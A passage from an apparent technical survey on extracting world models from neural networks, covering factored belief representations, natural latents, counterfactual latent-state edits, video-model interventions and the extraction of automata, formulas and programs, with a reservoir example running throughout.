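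A network needs fewer dimensions to store the states of the parts separately than to store their joint state, and the difference grows quickly with the number of parts. For five processes with three hidden states each, the joint state takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate states take only 5 × 2 = 10.

Separate storage loses information when an observation links the parts. Suppose an alarm means that at least one pump is broken. This rules out both pumps working, and leaves probabilities of 0.36 that only the first works, 0.06 that only the second works and 0.04 that neither does. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.78, 0.13 and 0.09. A network that stored only each pump's probability of working, 0.78 and 0.13, would imply a chance of about 10% that both work, even though the alarm has ruled that out.

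Shai and colleagues tested in 2026 whether transformers store the states of several processes jointly or separately. Each of 432 symbols combined the outputs of five processes, with nothing to mark which part came from which process. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas joint storage would have needed 135. The subspaces for the five processes had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined, so they overlapped only slightly. A larger network with room for the full joint state gave similar results.

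They then replaced some symbols with random ones. This links the parts, much as the alarm does, because the observer can't tell which symbols are real. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The activations stayed at that size when there was little noise, but later expanded when there was more. So transformers tend to separate parts even when this makes their predictions worse. A network that passes the subspace test may have missed a real connection between two parts, and a planner relying on it could overlook the chance of both parts failing together.

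### Parts that influence each other

The operators and the river respond to each other, so a model of the reservoir has to handle feedback. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, studied pairs of simulated agents in which each agent's output is the other's input. They proved that an observer who sees both outputs can keep separate beliefs about the two agents if those beliefs start out independent. Transformers trained on these outputs kept the beliefs separate, and linear probes recovered each one with an R² of at least 0.992.

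In an edit test, they also replaced the represented belief about one agent with one from a different sequence. The prediction moved about 98% of the way from what an ineffective edit would have given to the correct prediction for the altered beliefs. This is stronger evidence than the probe results, although the method did not work for every process they tried.

In another set of simulations, hiding one agent's outputs broke the separation. An ideal observer needed 8 dimensions when it saw everything and about 22 when those outputs were missing. The transformers went from an average of 16 dimensions to 27. Similarly, a logbook without the gate settings could make the operators and the river much harder to separate. If a network seems to have no parts, retraining it on fuller records may be enough to produce them.

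Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any process with two streams of data can be described as feedback between two agents. Finding a two-agent description that fits the data is therefore no evidence that the world contains two agents. Several such descriptions may fit equally well, and it is still unclear which one a transformer will learn.

### Ordinary language models

In pretrained language models the separation is only approximate. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. They then looked in ten models for two timers, the number of sentences since the last language switch and since the last topic change. For each timer they found the plane that best separated its three values, deleted that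 plane and retrained the probes. The average accuracies were as follows (chance is 33.3%):

| Timer | Nothing deleted | Its own plane deleted | The other timer's plane deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 89.7 | 42.6 | 88.8 |
| Topic | 48.6 | 39.9 | 48.1 |

Each timer depended mainly on its own plane, although the planes overlapped and each contained some information about the other timer. The mean state for each of the nine combinations of timer values was also close to the sum of two contributions, one from each timer. About 10% of the variation among these means did not fit such a sum, compared with 5% from sampling error alone and about 50% when the labels were shuffled.

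The edit test gave a worse result. Shifting a state towards a different timer value changed the probe's reading as intended 94% of the time. But Zhang and Marin-Llobet's shift of the language timer from one sentence to two had no consistent effect on whether the models continued in English or German. It affected the choice more than an equally large shift of the topic timer in only five of the ten models. The models do use the schedule, since their continuations depended on it. They may get it from other layers or from earlier words, which the edit left unchanged. Until someone finds where they get it, researchers can use the separated timers to monitor the models but not to answer counterfactual questions.

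All these studies started with known parts. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches a pretrained language model for unknown ones by grouping features and testing whether each group forms a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as belief states would. Only one group had support from both prediction and intervention, and the paper describes its findings as preliminary.

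### Designing a model with parts

Engineers can also build the parts into the model's architecture. An object-centred model divides the latent state into slots, ideally one for each object, and applies the same transition network to every slot and every pair of slots. With one slot per reservoir, a rule learned at reservoir 3 also applies at reservoir 7. But the design doesn't ensure that the slots match the objects. Two balls that always roll together can end up in one slot, just as a sparse autoencoder can merge an open gate with a wet day. And if one reservoir's gate leaks, that reservoir's slot has to represent the leak, or the shared rule will be wrong there.

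Language can help determine what the parts are. Wang and Huang (2025), in *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning*, modify DreamerV3 so that each word in an instruction such as "push ball" controls its own block of latent variables. They prove that a model that fits the data can recover each block under these assumptions:

- A smooth, invertible function produces the observations and rewards from the latent state and noise, so the observations lose no information about the state.
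- States with zero probability make up a negligible part of the state space.
- The probability density of the next state varies smoothly.
- Given the words, the previous state and the previous action, the latent variables are independent of one another.
- A block with n variables has at least n + 1 possible words, and their effects on it are sufficiently different.

If the verb block has three variables and the object block has four, this requires at least four verbs and five objects, though as few as eight tasks may be enough. The theorem separates the blocks but not the variables inside them. Its first assumption also fails whenever one object hides another from the camera.

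In simulated data that met the assumptions, each recovered block predicted its true counterpart with an R² between 0.91 and 0.95, and the other blocks with an R² of at most 0.12. The model's rollouts on unseen combinations were also better than those of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, but this comparison covered only three time points.

Wang and Huang then trained the model on 18 simulated robot tasks and gave it nine new ones, seven of which recombined familiar verbs and objects. The model had higher success rates on those seven than DreamerV3. But both models had 250,000 more steps of practice on each new task, and Wang and Huang retrained the transition model during those steps because, they explain, a verb such as "open" can mean different movements for a door and a window. The result shows that reusable parts speed up learning, but it is weaker evidence that a planner could rely on the model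 for an untried combination.

The edits also worked only partly. Changing the object block altered the objects in the decoded picture and left the robot's arm unchanged. Changing the verb block made the gripper disappear, which Wang and Huang consider reasonable because the gripper carries out the verb. But a successful change from "push" to "pull" would keep the gripper in the picture and change how it moves.

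### Natural latents

If capable systems tend to learn the same parts, and people would recognise them, extraction should become easier as models improve. This is the hope behind the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the most useful high-level concepts depend largely on the world and not on who is describing it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one version of this is a theorem. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

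- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine Λ.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two distant chunks are nearly independent.

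A natural latent Λ is a function of any variable Bob could use that satisfies mediation. Roughly, Bob's variable must carry everything that X₁ and X₂ share, and redundancy means that Λ is part of what they share. The converse is also true, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, and either one satisfies mediation. To guarantee that her variable is a function of whichever one Bob chooses, Alice needs a variable that X₁ and X₂ each determine, which is the redundancy condition.

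The result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. From the second batch, one can nearly always tell whether heads was the majority in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The two batches are independent once the bias is known, so by the theorem, knowing the bias must leave no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether heads was the majority.

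In the original reservoir example, however, the inflow is not a natural latent over the gate and the level. It satisfies mediation because it determines both, but it can't be recovered from either one alone. A gate at 1 leaves four possible inflows, and a level of 7 could mean an inflow of 2 or 4. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a network predicting the gate and the level represents the inflow, the confounder that a planner most needs to know about.

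The theorem also guarantees only that Bob's variable determines Alice's. The function connecting them may be very complicated, and the theorem doesn't imply that a linear probe can recover the variable or that the network keeps it in a separate part.

### One model or many

Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, gives a different reason to expect recognisable parts. Complex systems that work together tend to exchange information in a stable format. A world model has to supply information to many other parts of an agent, including its planner and its learned habits, so its concepts should follow consistent formats. Researchers who worked out these formats could interpret the whole model at once instead of one feature at a time.

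Ruthenis also expects advanced agents to have one unified world model. An AI that plays chess and argues with people could keep separate models for the two tasks. But if it argues with its opponent during a game, the quality of the opponent's moves may reveal how distracted they are, and the AI could start an argument to win the game. To use such connections, a planner must be able to combine information from anywhere in the model.

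This argument is plausible but speculative, and Ruthenis acknowledges that the evidence from language models points the other way. After researchers used an editing method called ROME to change a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model described the tower as being in Rome but did not mention it when the conversation was about Rome. If the model kept all its information about Rome in one place, the edit should have shown up in both cases. Edits to facts about cheese likewise did not carry over to particular kinds of cheese.

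Ruthenis suggests that such models may contain a unified world model that researchers have not yet found, or that one appears only in more capable systems. Both are possible, but they don't justify assuming that a particular network has a unified world model. The failures may also come partly from the editing method, which could have changed how the model looks up the tower without changing what it stores about Rome. These findings date from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026. The edits to the language timer are more recent, but they concern a passing feature of a document, not a stored fact.

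A commenter on the essay objected that a model can divide the same world into concepts in several ways, and that training affects which ones it learns. Ruthenis gives the example that concepts grouping people by ethnicity can't be combined to recover the concept of a mathematician. The commenter concluded that interpreting a finished model isn't enough, because the search for useful concepts has to influence how the model learns. Another participant replied that an AI would learn only the concepts it had a use for, but that a stronger version of the objection would mean the natural abstraction hypothesis was false.

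The objection seems right for planning and is compatible with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which applies only when both agents predict the same observations. Engineers can use this by choosing what the network has to predict. Suppose they install two gauges upstream that each give the inflow to the nearest metre, with independent errors. The inflow is then a natural latent over the two readings. Any variable in the network that fully accounts for the agreement between the gauges must determine the inflow, even if finding it still takes a flexible probe.

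## Asking the model what would have happened otherwise

If a network represents the hidden circumstances of a case, such as the inflow on a particular day, people can in principle use it to work out how that case would have gone under a different action. Engineers could then ask whether a proposed rule would have prevented last year's flood, as well as how it would perform in an average year.

### The three steps inside a network

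In a network, the three steps of a counterfactual (infer the circumstances, change one thing, predict again) become:

1. Run the encoder over the recorded observations and actions. In the notation of Zidan and colleagues, this gives q(s | h), a distribution over the latent state s given the history h.
2. Replace an action, edit an observation, or overwrite part of the latent state.
3. Run the transition forward from there, with no new observations from the recorded case.

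Rolling the model out under another action usually leaves out part of the first step of this procedure, because the latent state at the moment of the action reflects only what came before it, even though the best evidence about the circumstances often comes afterwards.

Suppose a robot pushes a ball across an uneven floor. A soft push sends the ball 2 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a hard push sends it 4 metres, with a standard deviation of 1. On one occasion the robot pushed softly and the ball rolled 2.5 metres. A rollout from just before the push, with a hard push substituted, gives an average of 4 metres, which is the forecast for hard pushes in general. But the ball had rolled one standard deviation further than expected, which suggests that this stretch of floor was smooth. The counterfactual for this occasion carries the same deviation over to the hard push,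 giving 4 + 1 × 1 = 5 metres.

Some world models draw the random part z of their latent state from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For these models, one can do the same calculation at every step. One infers z using the later observations, recovers the noise as ε = (z − μ)/σ, and reuses ε with the mean and standard deviation the model predicts for the other action. Drawing fresh noise would change the random circumstances as well as the action.

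This recipe assumes that the noise acts the same way under both actions, which training can't guarantee. Suppose a machine has two buttons that each start it half the time, and someone pressed A and it started. B would have started it too if both buttons depend on the same loose wire, but not if a hidden switch connects only one button at a time. No experiment that presses one button at a time can tell these machines apart, and a network trained on either would learn the same two probabilities. So networks with identical forecasts can imply opposite counterfactuals, depending on how their programs happen to use random numbers. This doesn't matter for choosing which button to press next, but it does for deciding whether someone could have avoided a past failure.

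The record usually also leaves some circumstances uncertain, so the first step gives only a belief over possible states, and the counterfactual question has a range of answers. A researcher can sample many states from this belief. For each state, they can run the original and the changed action with the same noise and compare the two outcomes.

To test whether a network carries hidden properties into a counterfactual, researchers can use two histories that end in the same visible scene but differ in something hidden, such as the weight of a ball. The same change should then have different effects. If the network predicts the same outcome for both, it is averaging over the possible values of the hidden property.

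### One edit and twelve steps

Many edits in earlier experiments changed only a probe's reading or the next prediction. A counterfactual also requires the altered state to develop correctly by itself. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* with two discs that move around a square arena and bounce off each other and the walls.

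The simulator is deterministic, and eight numbers describe the discs' positions and velocities. A recurrent network with a latent state of 192 numbers receives noisy readings of all eight for the first five steps and again at the step of the edit. At other steps it has to track the discs without readings. In the main experiment, Liu and Chen trained the network on pairs of trajectories. One trajectory shows what happened, and the other has the same history and measurement noise until one velocity component of one disc abruptly changes by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264 in either direction.

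They first gave the edited readings directly to the network and let it run. On three newly trained networks, at least 92.2% of cases passed in each of these tests. So the networks could continue the altered trajectory when they received it as input, and any later failure would be due to the edit of the latent state.

They then built that edit as follows:

1. For 1,024 pairs, record the latent state at step 7 with the original readings (z) and with the edited ones (z′), and take the difference Δz = z′ − z. Stack the differences as rows of a matrix D, with 1,024 rows and 192 columns.
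2. Apply a singular value decomposition, D = LΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the differences' total squared length they account for. Keep the first r as a basis U.
3. Write each difference as r coefficients, c = UᵀΔz. Fit a linear map with a constant term that predicts c from twelve numbers: the four possible velocity changes and the eight current positions and velocities.
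4. For a new case, use the map to compute c from the current state and the requested change, and add Uc to the latent state once.
5. Let the network run for twelve steps with no observations and no further edits, decode the result and compare it with the simulator.

For example, if every difference were a multiple of (1, 1, 0), one direction would be enough and c would be a single number. With r = 4, the basis has 768 numbers and the map has 52. The map never receives the latent state that the edited readings would have produced, so it can't copy the answer. The map does receive the true positions and velocities from the simulator, which someone working with a real system would have to measure.

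Liu and Chen set thresholds in advance for five errors, and a case passed if all five errors were below them. The errors covered the edited velocity, other quantities such as the distance between the discs, the twelve following steps, the coordinates that should not have changed at the edit, and violations of the simulator's physics. At least 80% of cases had to pass in each of two groups. In one group, neither trajectory contained a collision, and in the other, the original trajectory contained one and the edit affected what followed.

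On three development networks, they tried 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32 directions. One and two failed, and four was the smallest number that passed, though they didn't test three. Four would be expected if each of the four velocity components had its own direction, but the individual directions need not correspond to velocities, since any rotation of the four produces the same edits.

Liu and Chen then fixed the procedure and repeated it on three new networks, each with its own basis and map. These are the shares of cases that passed:

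| New network | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The third network missed the 80% requirement for trajectories without collisions, so two of the three networks passed on both strata, the minimum set beforehand. Random edits of the same length failed on all three. The basis and map fitted at step 7 also worked unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9 on two of the three networks.

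The thresholds are fairly loose, however. Without a collision, the edited velocity can be wrong by up to 0.14 to 0.16, depending on the disc and the axis, and still meet the velocity criterion. This tolerance is larger than two of the three edit sizes, 0.066 and 0.132, so an otherwise accurate rollout with no edit would meet the criterion for both. If the three sizes are about equally common, such a rollout would still fail the 80% requirement because of the largest changes. But passing the test is weak evidence that small edits work. Reporting pass rates separately for each size would settle this.

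The procedure also handled requests to change both velocity components of one disc, although Liu and Chen had fitted the map only to single changes. In networks that had never trained on combined changes, the median pass rate was 0.901, compared with 0.970 when the network received the edited readings directly. In networks that had, the rates were 0.980 and 0.990. The map is linear apart from its constant, so it combines requests by addition. The networks' own responses were much less additive. On a scale from 0 (the response to both changes equals the sum of the separate responses) to 2, the median error was 0.624 without training on combined changes and 0.495 with it.

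Four directions are enough to start the altered future, but not enough to simulate the discs from then on. In a linear approximation of one step of the network, only 1.6% to 2.8% of the strength of the four directions' effect stayed within those directions, and the rest passed into the other 188 dimensions. A planner would therefore still have to run the whole network.

Edits to positions failed. Liu and Chen shifted one coordinate by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 and left the velocities unchanged. The intended edits passed the basic rollout test on all three development networks, but so did random edits and no edit at all, so passing that test alone doesn't show that an edit worked. None of the three networks passed the controls for specificity. The shifts may have been too small for the test, because the tolerance for velocities, if applied to positions, would allow errors of 0.22 to 0.27, which is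 more than the largest shift. The result therefore doesn't show that the networks lack a usable representation of position.

The experiment is a good test of changing one thing and predicting again, but a weak test of inferring hidden circumstances. The network receives every position and velocity at the moment of the edit, and nothing random happens afterward, so the arena has no hidden factor like the unmeasured smoothness of a floor. Every action was also zero, so the networks never had to predict the result of a different action.

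The directions are also limited because they come from differences that edited inputs produced. They reproduce a change the researchers could already make by editing the input, and can't by themselves change a variable that no input displays. Liu and Chen fitted the directions only in networks trained on altered trajectories. Networks trained only on unaltered trajectories passed 88.1% of the combined changes when given the edited readings, so they may contain similar directions, but nobody has checked yet.

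### Changing the input instead

When a model accepts flexible inputs, researchers can ask counterfactual questions without editing its latent state. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) introduced a way to do this with video. Researchers add a small marker to one frame and find where it appears in the predicted next frame. The marker's displacement shows how that point moved, and if the marker vanishes, something has covered the point.

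Kotar, Lee, Venkatesh and colleagues at Stanford developed the idea further in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025). They trained a network with 7 billion parameters on about 1.4 trillion tokens from 3 million video clips. The network can predict any patch of a frame from any set of other patches. Its tokenizer encodes each patch separately, so changing one patch doesn't change its neighbours' codes.

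To extract motion, they compare two predictions:

1. Give the network the first frame and a random selection of real patches from the second.
2. Record the probabilities it assigns to the contents of every other patch in the second frame.
3. Add a faint dot to patch i of the first frame and repeat, with the same revealed patches.
4. Find the patch j whose probabilities changed most. The point moved from i to j.

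The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities with and without the dot. Suppose a patch has two possible contents that are equally likely without the dot. If the dot changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. If it changes them to 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is 0.005.

Revealing patches takes the place of inferring the hidden circumstances. From a single frame, the network could predict a person walking either way. A few patches of the real next frame show which way the person went, and both predictions then use that information. Kotar and colleagues report that revealing fewer than 10% of the patches often leaves almost no uncertainty about the rest.

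Objects and depth require larger changes. To find an object, the researchers copy one of its patches to a slightly different place in the next frame and see what else moves with it. To estimate depth, they shift the camera sideways by a distance b. Near points move further across the picture than distant ones, and a point's depth is proportional to b/d, where d is how far it moves.

| Extracted quantity | Test | This method | Best rival listed |
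|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | DAVIS, real videos | 65.2 | 58.7 |
| Motion | Kubric, simulated videos | 81.7 | 84.6 |
| Objects | SpelkeBench | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Depth | NYUD | 0.873 | 0.857 |
| Depth | BONN | 0.889 | 0.827 |

The motion scores give the percentage of points placed within a set distance of their true position, averaged over several such distances. The object scores measure how much the predicted and true outlines overlap, and the depth scores give the share of pixels within about 25% of the true depth. The motion results on real videos are impressive because the rival method was trained on correct answers and this one was not. The object score is less certain, because the paper's text gives 0.57 and its results table gives 0.65.

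At first, finding objects and depth also relied on a separate motion estimator to compare the original and predicted frames. Kotar and colleagues later added motion as a new kind of token and continued training, so that the network could take motion as an input and predict it directly. The object score rose from 0.58 to 0.65. The error in predicting a frame half a second ahead fell from 307 to 173 on YouTube videos and from 223 to 198 on DAVIS, though part of this may come from the additional training. The earlier version had often predicted a still scene when the scene was clearly in motion, and such predictions can't be used to determine what would have moved.

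They also use the method to look for dependence between objects. For two objects in a stack, A and B, they give A a small push, measure the probability that B moves, and then do the reverse. For example, if moving a book moves the cup on top of it but moving the cup leaves the book still, the cup depends on the book. This produces something close to a causal graph of one scene, but the paper gives only examples and no accuracy figures.

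I think the main weakness of this approach is that it doesn't distinguish observing a change from causing it. Kotar and colleagues describe an artificial patch as an intervention, but they also explain that the network treats everything in the prompt as observed evidence. Suppose someone copies the patch of one flag to show it blowing left. The network may predict that every other flag moves too, because wind would explain the first one's movement. That is a reasonable inference from an observation, but pulling one flag to the left by hand would not move the rest. The confusion may be harmless or even useful when the aim is to find parts that move together. In planning, it is the same mistake as inferring the effect of operating a gate from the logbook.

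Holding fixed the patches that show the other flags would prevent the error, but it would also hide any real effect on them. A better check is to test cases where two things share a cause but don't affect each other, and confirm that moving one doesn't change the other. Editing the latent state doesn't automatically avoid the problem. Liu and Chen's edits reproduce the network's response to altered readings, so they would also reproduce any wrong inference the network drew from those readings.

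### Changes that should not matter

A model that represents the physics of a scene should forecast a fall equally well whether the camera is on the left or the right. Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (*CRONOS*, 2026) tested seven families of open video models on short simulated clips in which an object falls from an edge, hits another object, or rolls behind something and reappears. They rendered every event in several versions that differed in the camera position, the surroundings, the type of object or its colour.

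The first frame doesn't determine the outcome, because it doesn't show how fast the object is moving. The evaluation therefore simulated three plausible outcomes for each version and compared the model's video with the closest one. A video succeeded if its background, motion, appearance, shapes and physical plausibility all passed thresholds based on human ratings, and no object disappeared.

The best model, MiniMax-H3, succeeded on 36% of videos. Cosmos3-Super succeeded on 30% when given five frames and 19% when given one. The others ranged from 1% to 23%. These figures understate how much physics the best models have learned, since success also requires a steady background and stable appearance. A vision-language model scored Cosmos3-Super and MiniMax-H3 above 0.9 out of 1 on physical plausibility alone. But some other models produced clean, stable videos in which events didn't unfold as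 they should.

To measure consistency, Begiristain and colleagues compute a sensitivity:

sensitivity = (average difference in score between versions) / (average difference in score between random seeds)

If moving the camera changes a score by 0.12 on average and changing the seed changes it by 0.08, the sensitivity is 1.5. The models were least sensitive to changes of colour. Moving the camera caused large differences in every model, although the event was identical. The more successful models were generally more consistent, with a rank correlation of −0.87 between success and sensitivity.

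The larger model did worse in the one size comparison available. With five frames as input, the 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos2.5 had a success rate of 23%, compared with 14% for the 14-billion-parameter version. A single pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend.

Sensitivity compares the quality of the videos, not their content. A model that is equally bad from every angle would score well, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. *CRONOS* also doesn't test counterfactuals in the full sense, because the models start each version afresh and don't have to use anything they inferred from an earlier outcome.

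Five frames reveal the object's direction and speed, which are hidden in a single frame. With this extra evidence, the predictions' sensitivity to irrelevant details fell in ten of twelve combinations of model and event and stayed the same in the other two. For planning, this suggests giving a model as much of the recorded case as it can accept before changing anything.

### Questions in words

One can ask a language model a counterfactual question directly, but it is hard to find out how the model arrived at its answer. A good question therefore leads to different numerical answers depending on whether the model infers the circumstances.

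Suppose a device has a battery that holds charge with probability 0.9. Buttons A and B each work with probability 0.8, independently, if the battery has charge. Someone pressed A and nothing happened. Would B have worked? The failure makes a flat battery more likely. The probability that the battery has charge falls to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.64

so the probability that B would have worked is 0.64 × 0.8, or about 0.51. An answer of 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) would mean that the model had ignored the failure and described an ordinary day.

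A correct answer shows that the model can apply the procedure to a causal model written out in the prompt, but not that it has such a causal model itself. To test that, the researcher would have to give the model only records of the device, without the rules, then edit the model's representation of the charge and see whether the forecast for B changes.

The editing experiments on language models described earlier give only indirect and mixed evidence. Edits to belief states changed the models' predictions, but edits to the language timer had no consistent effect on what the models wrote. Neither experiment tested what would have happened in an earlier case.

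Researchers have also begun to connect verbal questions to video prediction. *FlowBench* (2026) describes a successor to the Stanford model that accepts text as well as images. Given a picture and a text prompt, it can predict the motion, use that motion to predict the next picture, and then answer in words. People can inspect the intermediate steps to see whether a wrong answer began with the wrong motion. They would still need to check that the answer depends on those steps, for example by replacing the predicted motion and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

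### Controls

Before relying on a counterfactual from a network, a researcher should run these checks:

- **No change.** Run the original case from the inferred state with the inferred noise. If the result differs from what happened, the inference is wrong or the rollout is inaccurate.
- **The same change through the input.** Where possible, give the network the altered observation and compare its rollout with the simulator. If this fails, editing the latent state is unlikely to help.
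- **No edit.** Score the unedited rollout against the altered outcome. If it passes, the change is too small or the tolerance too loose.
- **A request for zero change.** The map from requests to edits should produce no effect here, which a map with a constant term doesn't guarantee.
- **Random edits of the same length.** If they do as well as the intended edit, the test is measuring general sensitivity.
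- **The wrong object, direction or time.** An edit meant for disc A should not produce the future requested for disc B.
- **Things that should stay the same.** At the moment of the edit, only the chosen variable and quantities calculated from it should change. Later, only its effects should.
- **Effects without causes.** Changing an effect should not change its cause, or other effects of that cause. If it does, the network is treating the change as evidence.
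- **Different hidden circumstances.** Histories that end in the same visible scene should lead to different answers if something hidden differs and matters to the outcome.
- **Irrelevant differences.** A new camera angle or colour should not change the answer by more than a new random seed does.
- **New networks.** Fix the procedure and the thresholds, train again from different starting weights, and report every network, including those that fail.

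## Writing the extracted structure as a program, automaton or graph

By this stage a researcher may have probes for the inflow, the gate and the level, a list of causal arrows that survived editing, and evidence that one rule covers every gate. To plan with these findings, the researcher has to combine them into a single program, automaton or graph that takes a state and an action and gives the next state without calling the network.

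People can read an extracted program, automaton or graph, correct part of it, and run it many times with little compute. A computer may also be able to prove, for example, that no permitted sequence of gate settings raises the water level above 9 metres. A thousand safe rollouts of the network wouldn't prove this, because the next one might exceed that level.

A written model contains only the regularities that somebody managed to express. The other things the network learned may include the rare conditions that matter most to a plan. The written model also goes out of date whenever engineers retrain the network.

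The main forms suit different questions:

| Form | The reservoir in this form | Good for | Bad at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | A list of states (low, normal, high) and the moves between them | Checking every state that a plan could reach | Continuous quantities, which it has to round |
| Equation | L = 6 + U − G | Seeing how much one quantity changes another | Rules with many exceptions |
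| Program | A loop that updates each reservoir in turn | Many objects, memory and special cases | Staying short enough to read |
| Causal graph | Arrows from U to G, U to L and G to L | Seeing what an intervention can affect | Sizes of effects, unless equations accompany it |

Programs, automata and graphs can be combined. A structural causal model joins a graph to equations, and a program can apply the same equation to ten reservoirs.

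### Automata from questions and answers

Early methods for turning recurrent networks into automata divided the range of each number in the network's internal state into intervals and treated every combination of intervals as a possible state. With 50 numbers and two intervals each, that gives 2⁵⁰ combinations. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoided this by using the network as a teacher for Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987).

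Suppose a network reads a list of wet and dry days and answers whether the reservoir is overflowing. It has learned that this happens whenever the last two days were both wet. The algorithm would recover the rule like this:

1. Ask the network about short lists. "Wet" gets a no, and "wet, wet" gets a yes.
2. Look for histories that need separate states. Adding a wet day to an empty list gives a no, while adding one to "wet" gives a yes, so these two histories can't share a state.
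3. Once the answers are consistent, propose the smallest automaton that fits them. Here it has three states, for no wet days at the end of the list, one, and two or more.
4. Find a list on which the automaton and the network disagree, and use it to refine the automaton. Stop if there is none.

The last step is the hard one because there are infinitely many lists. Weiss and colleagues build a second, rough automaton by grouping the network's internal states, starting with everything in one group. They explore the two automata side by side until they find a conflict, then run the network on the lists involved. This either gives them a counterexample to the proposed automaton or shows that the grouping is wrong, in which case they split one group in two. Even when the two automata agree, both could still differ from the network.

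The extraction recovered the exact automaton behind the training data for 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated automata. For targets with ten states and three input symbols, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of sequences on average, even at a length of 1,000. Each extraction had a 30-second limit. These are small problems, although the networks had up to 500 hidden units per layer.

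The method failed on one network that had learned to recognise simple email addresses with perfect accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The method soon produced a counterexample, "25.net", which the network wrongly accepted. After about three minutes, the proposed automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training examples. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. Someone extracting a world model should treat an automaton that keeps growing as a warning about the network, not only as a reason to allow more time.

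A finite automaton also can't follow nesting of unlimited depth, as in balanced brackets or tasks within tasks. Automata extracted from networks trained on balanced brackets handled eight levels. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) extracts grammars that handle nesting. The method needs only the network's yes-or-no answers, so it works on transformers. It compares the grammar with the network on random samples. If a grammar were wrong on 1% of cases, it would agree with the network on 300 random cases with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 agreements are fairly good evidence of an error rate below 1%, but only for the kind of cases sampled. da Silva and Yovine point out that an earlier version of the method tested only well-formed sequences and so missed whatever the network did with others. They therefore sample more widely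 and estimate how far the network departs from any grammar of this kind.

### Equations from parts of a network

Automata suit worlds with a few distinct states. For continuous quantities, the usual tool is symbolic regression, but the search for a formula becomes hopeless with many variables. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made it manageable by fitting formulas to parts of a network:

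1. Build a network from parts that match the problem. For moving particles, one function computes a message for each pair, and another turns the sum of a particle's messages into its acceleration.
2. Train it, with some pressure to keep the messages small.
3. Fit a formula to each function separately.
4. Put the formulas in place of the functions and refit their constants to the data.

If fitting each of two functions means searching a billion formulas, fitting them separately takes two billion trials, while fitting them together takes a billion times a billion.

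Step 3 needs a rule for when to stop adding terms. Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula with the largest value of

−Δ log(error) / Δ(complexity)

where complexity counts the symbols in the formula, with extra weight for operations such as logarithms. For a force proportional to 1/r, going from complexity 14 to 16 cut the error from 2.48 to 0.47, a score of 0.84. Going on to 18 cut it only to 0.42, a score of 0.05. The formula at 16 was the correct law.

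The experiments covered four laws in two and three dimensions, with four or eight particles. When the message had exactly as many numbers as space has dimensions, the method recovered the law in all eight cases. With 100 numbers and a penalty on their size, it recovered six, and with a penalty that pushed unused numbers towards random noise, four. With 100 numbers and no penalty, it recovered none, although those networks predicted accelerations about as well as the others. A low prediction error therefore doesn't show that a readable formula can be extracted, and restricting the network before training makes extracting one more likely.

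They then applied the method to a simulation of dark matter, where nobody knew the formula in advance. The task was to predict how much excess matter surrounds each clump from the clumps near it. The extracted formula had an error of 0.088, against 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. In a further test, Cranmer and colleagues left the densest fifth of the clumps out of training:

| | Error on training data | Error on the densest clumps |
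|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula predicted dark matter better in unfamiliar conditions than the network it came from, so it is not a faithful description of the network there. The two must differ by at least 0.05 on average on the densest clumps. A planner would prefer the formula, but someone auditing the network would need to know about the difference.

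### Programs from internal states

Formulas alone don't handle memory. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present MIPS, a method that turns small recurrent networks into Python code automatically:

1. Train the smallest network that performs the task perfectly.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler equivalent form, for example by choosing coordinates in which the internal numbers affect one another as little as possible.
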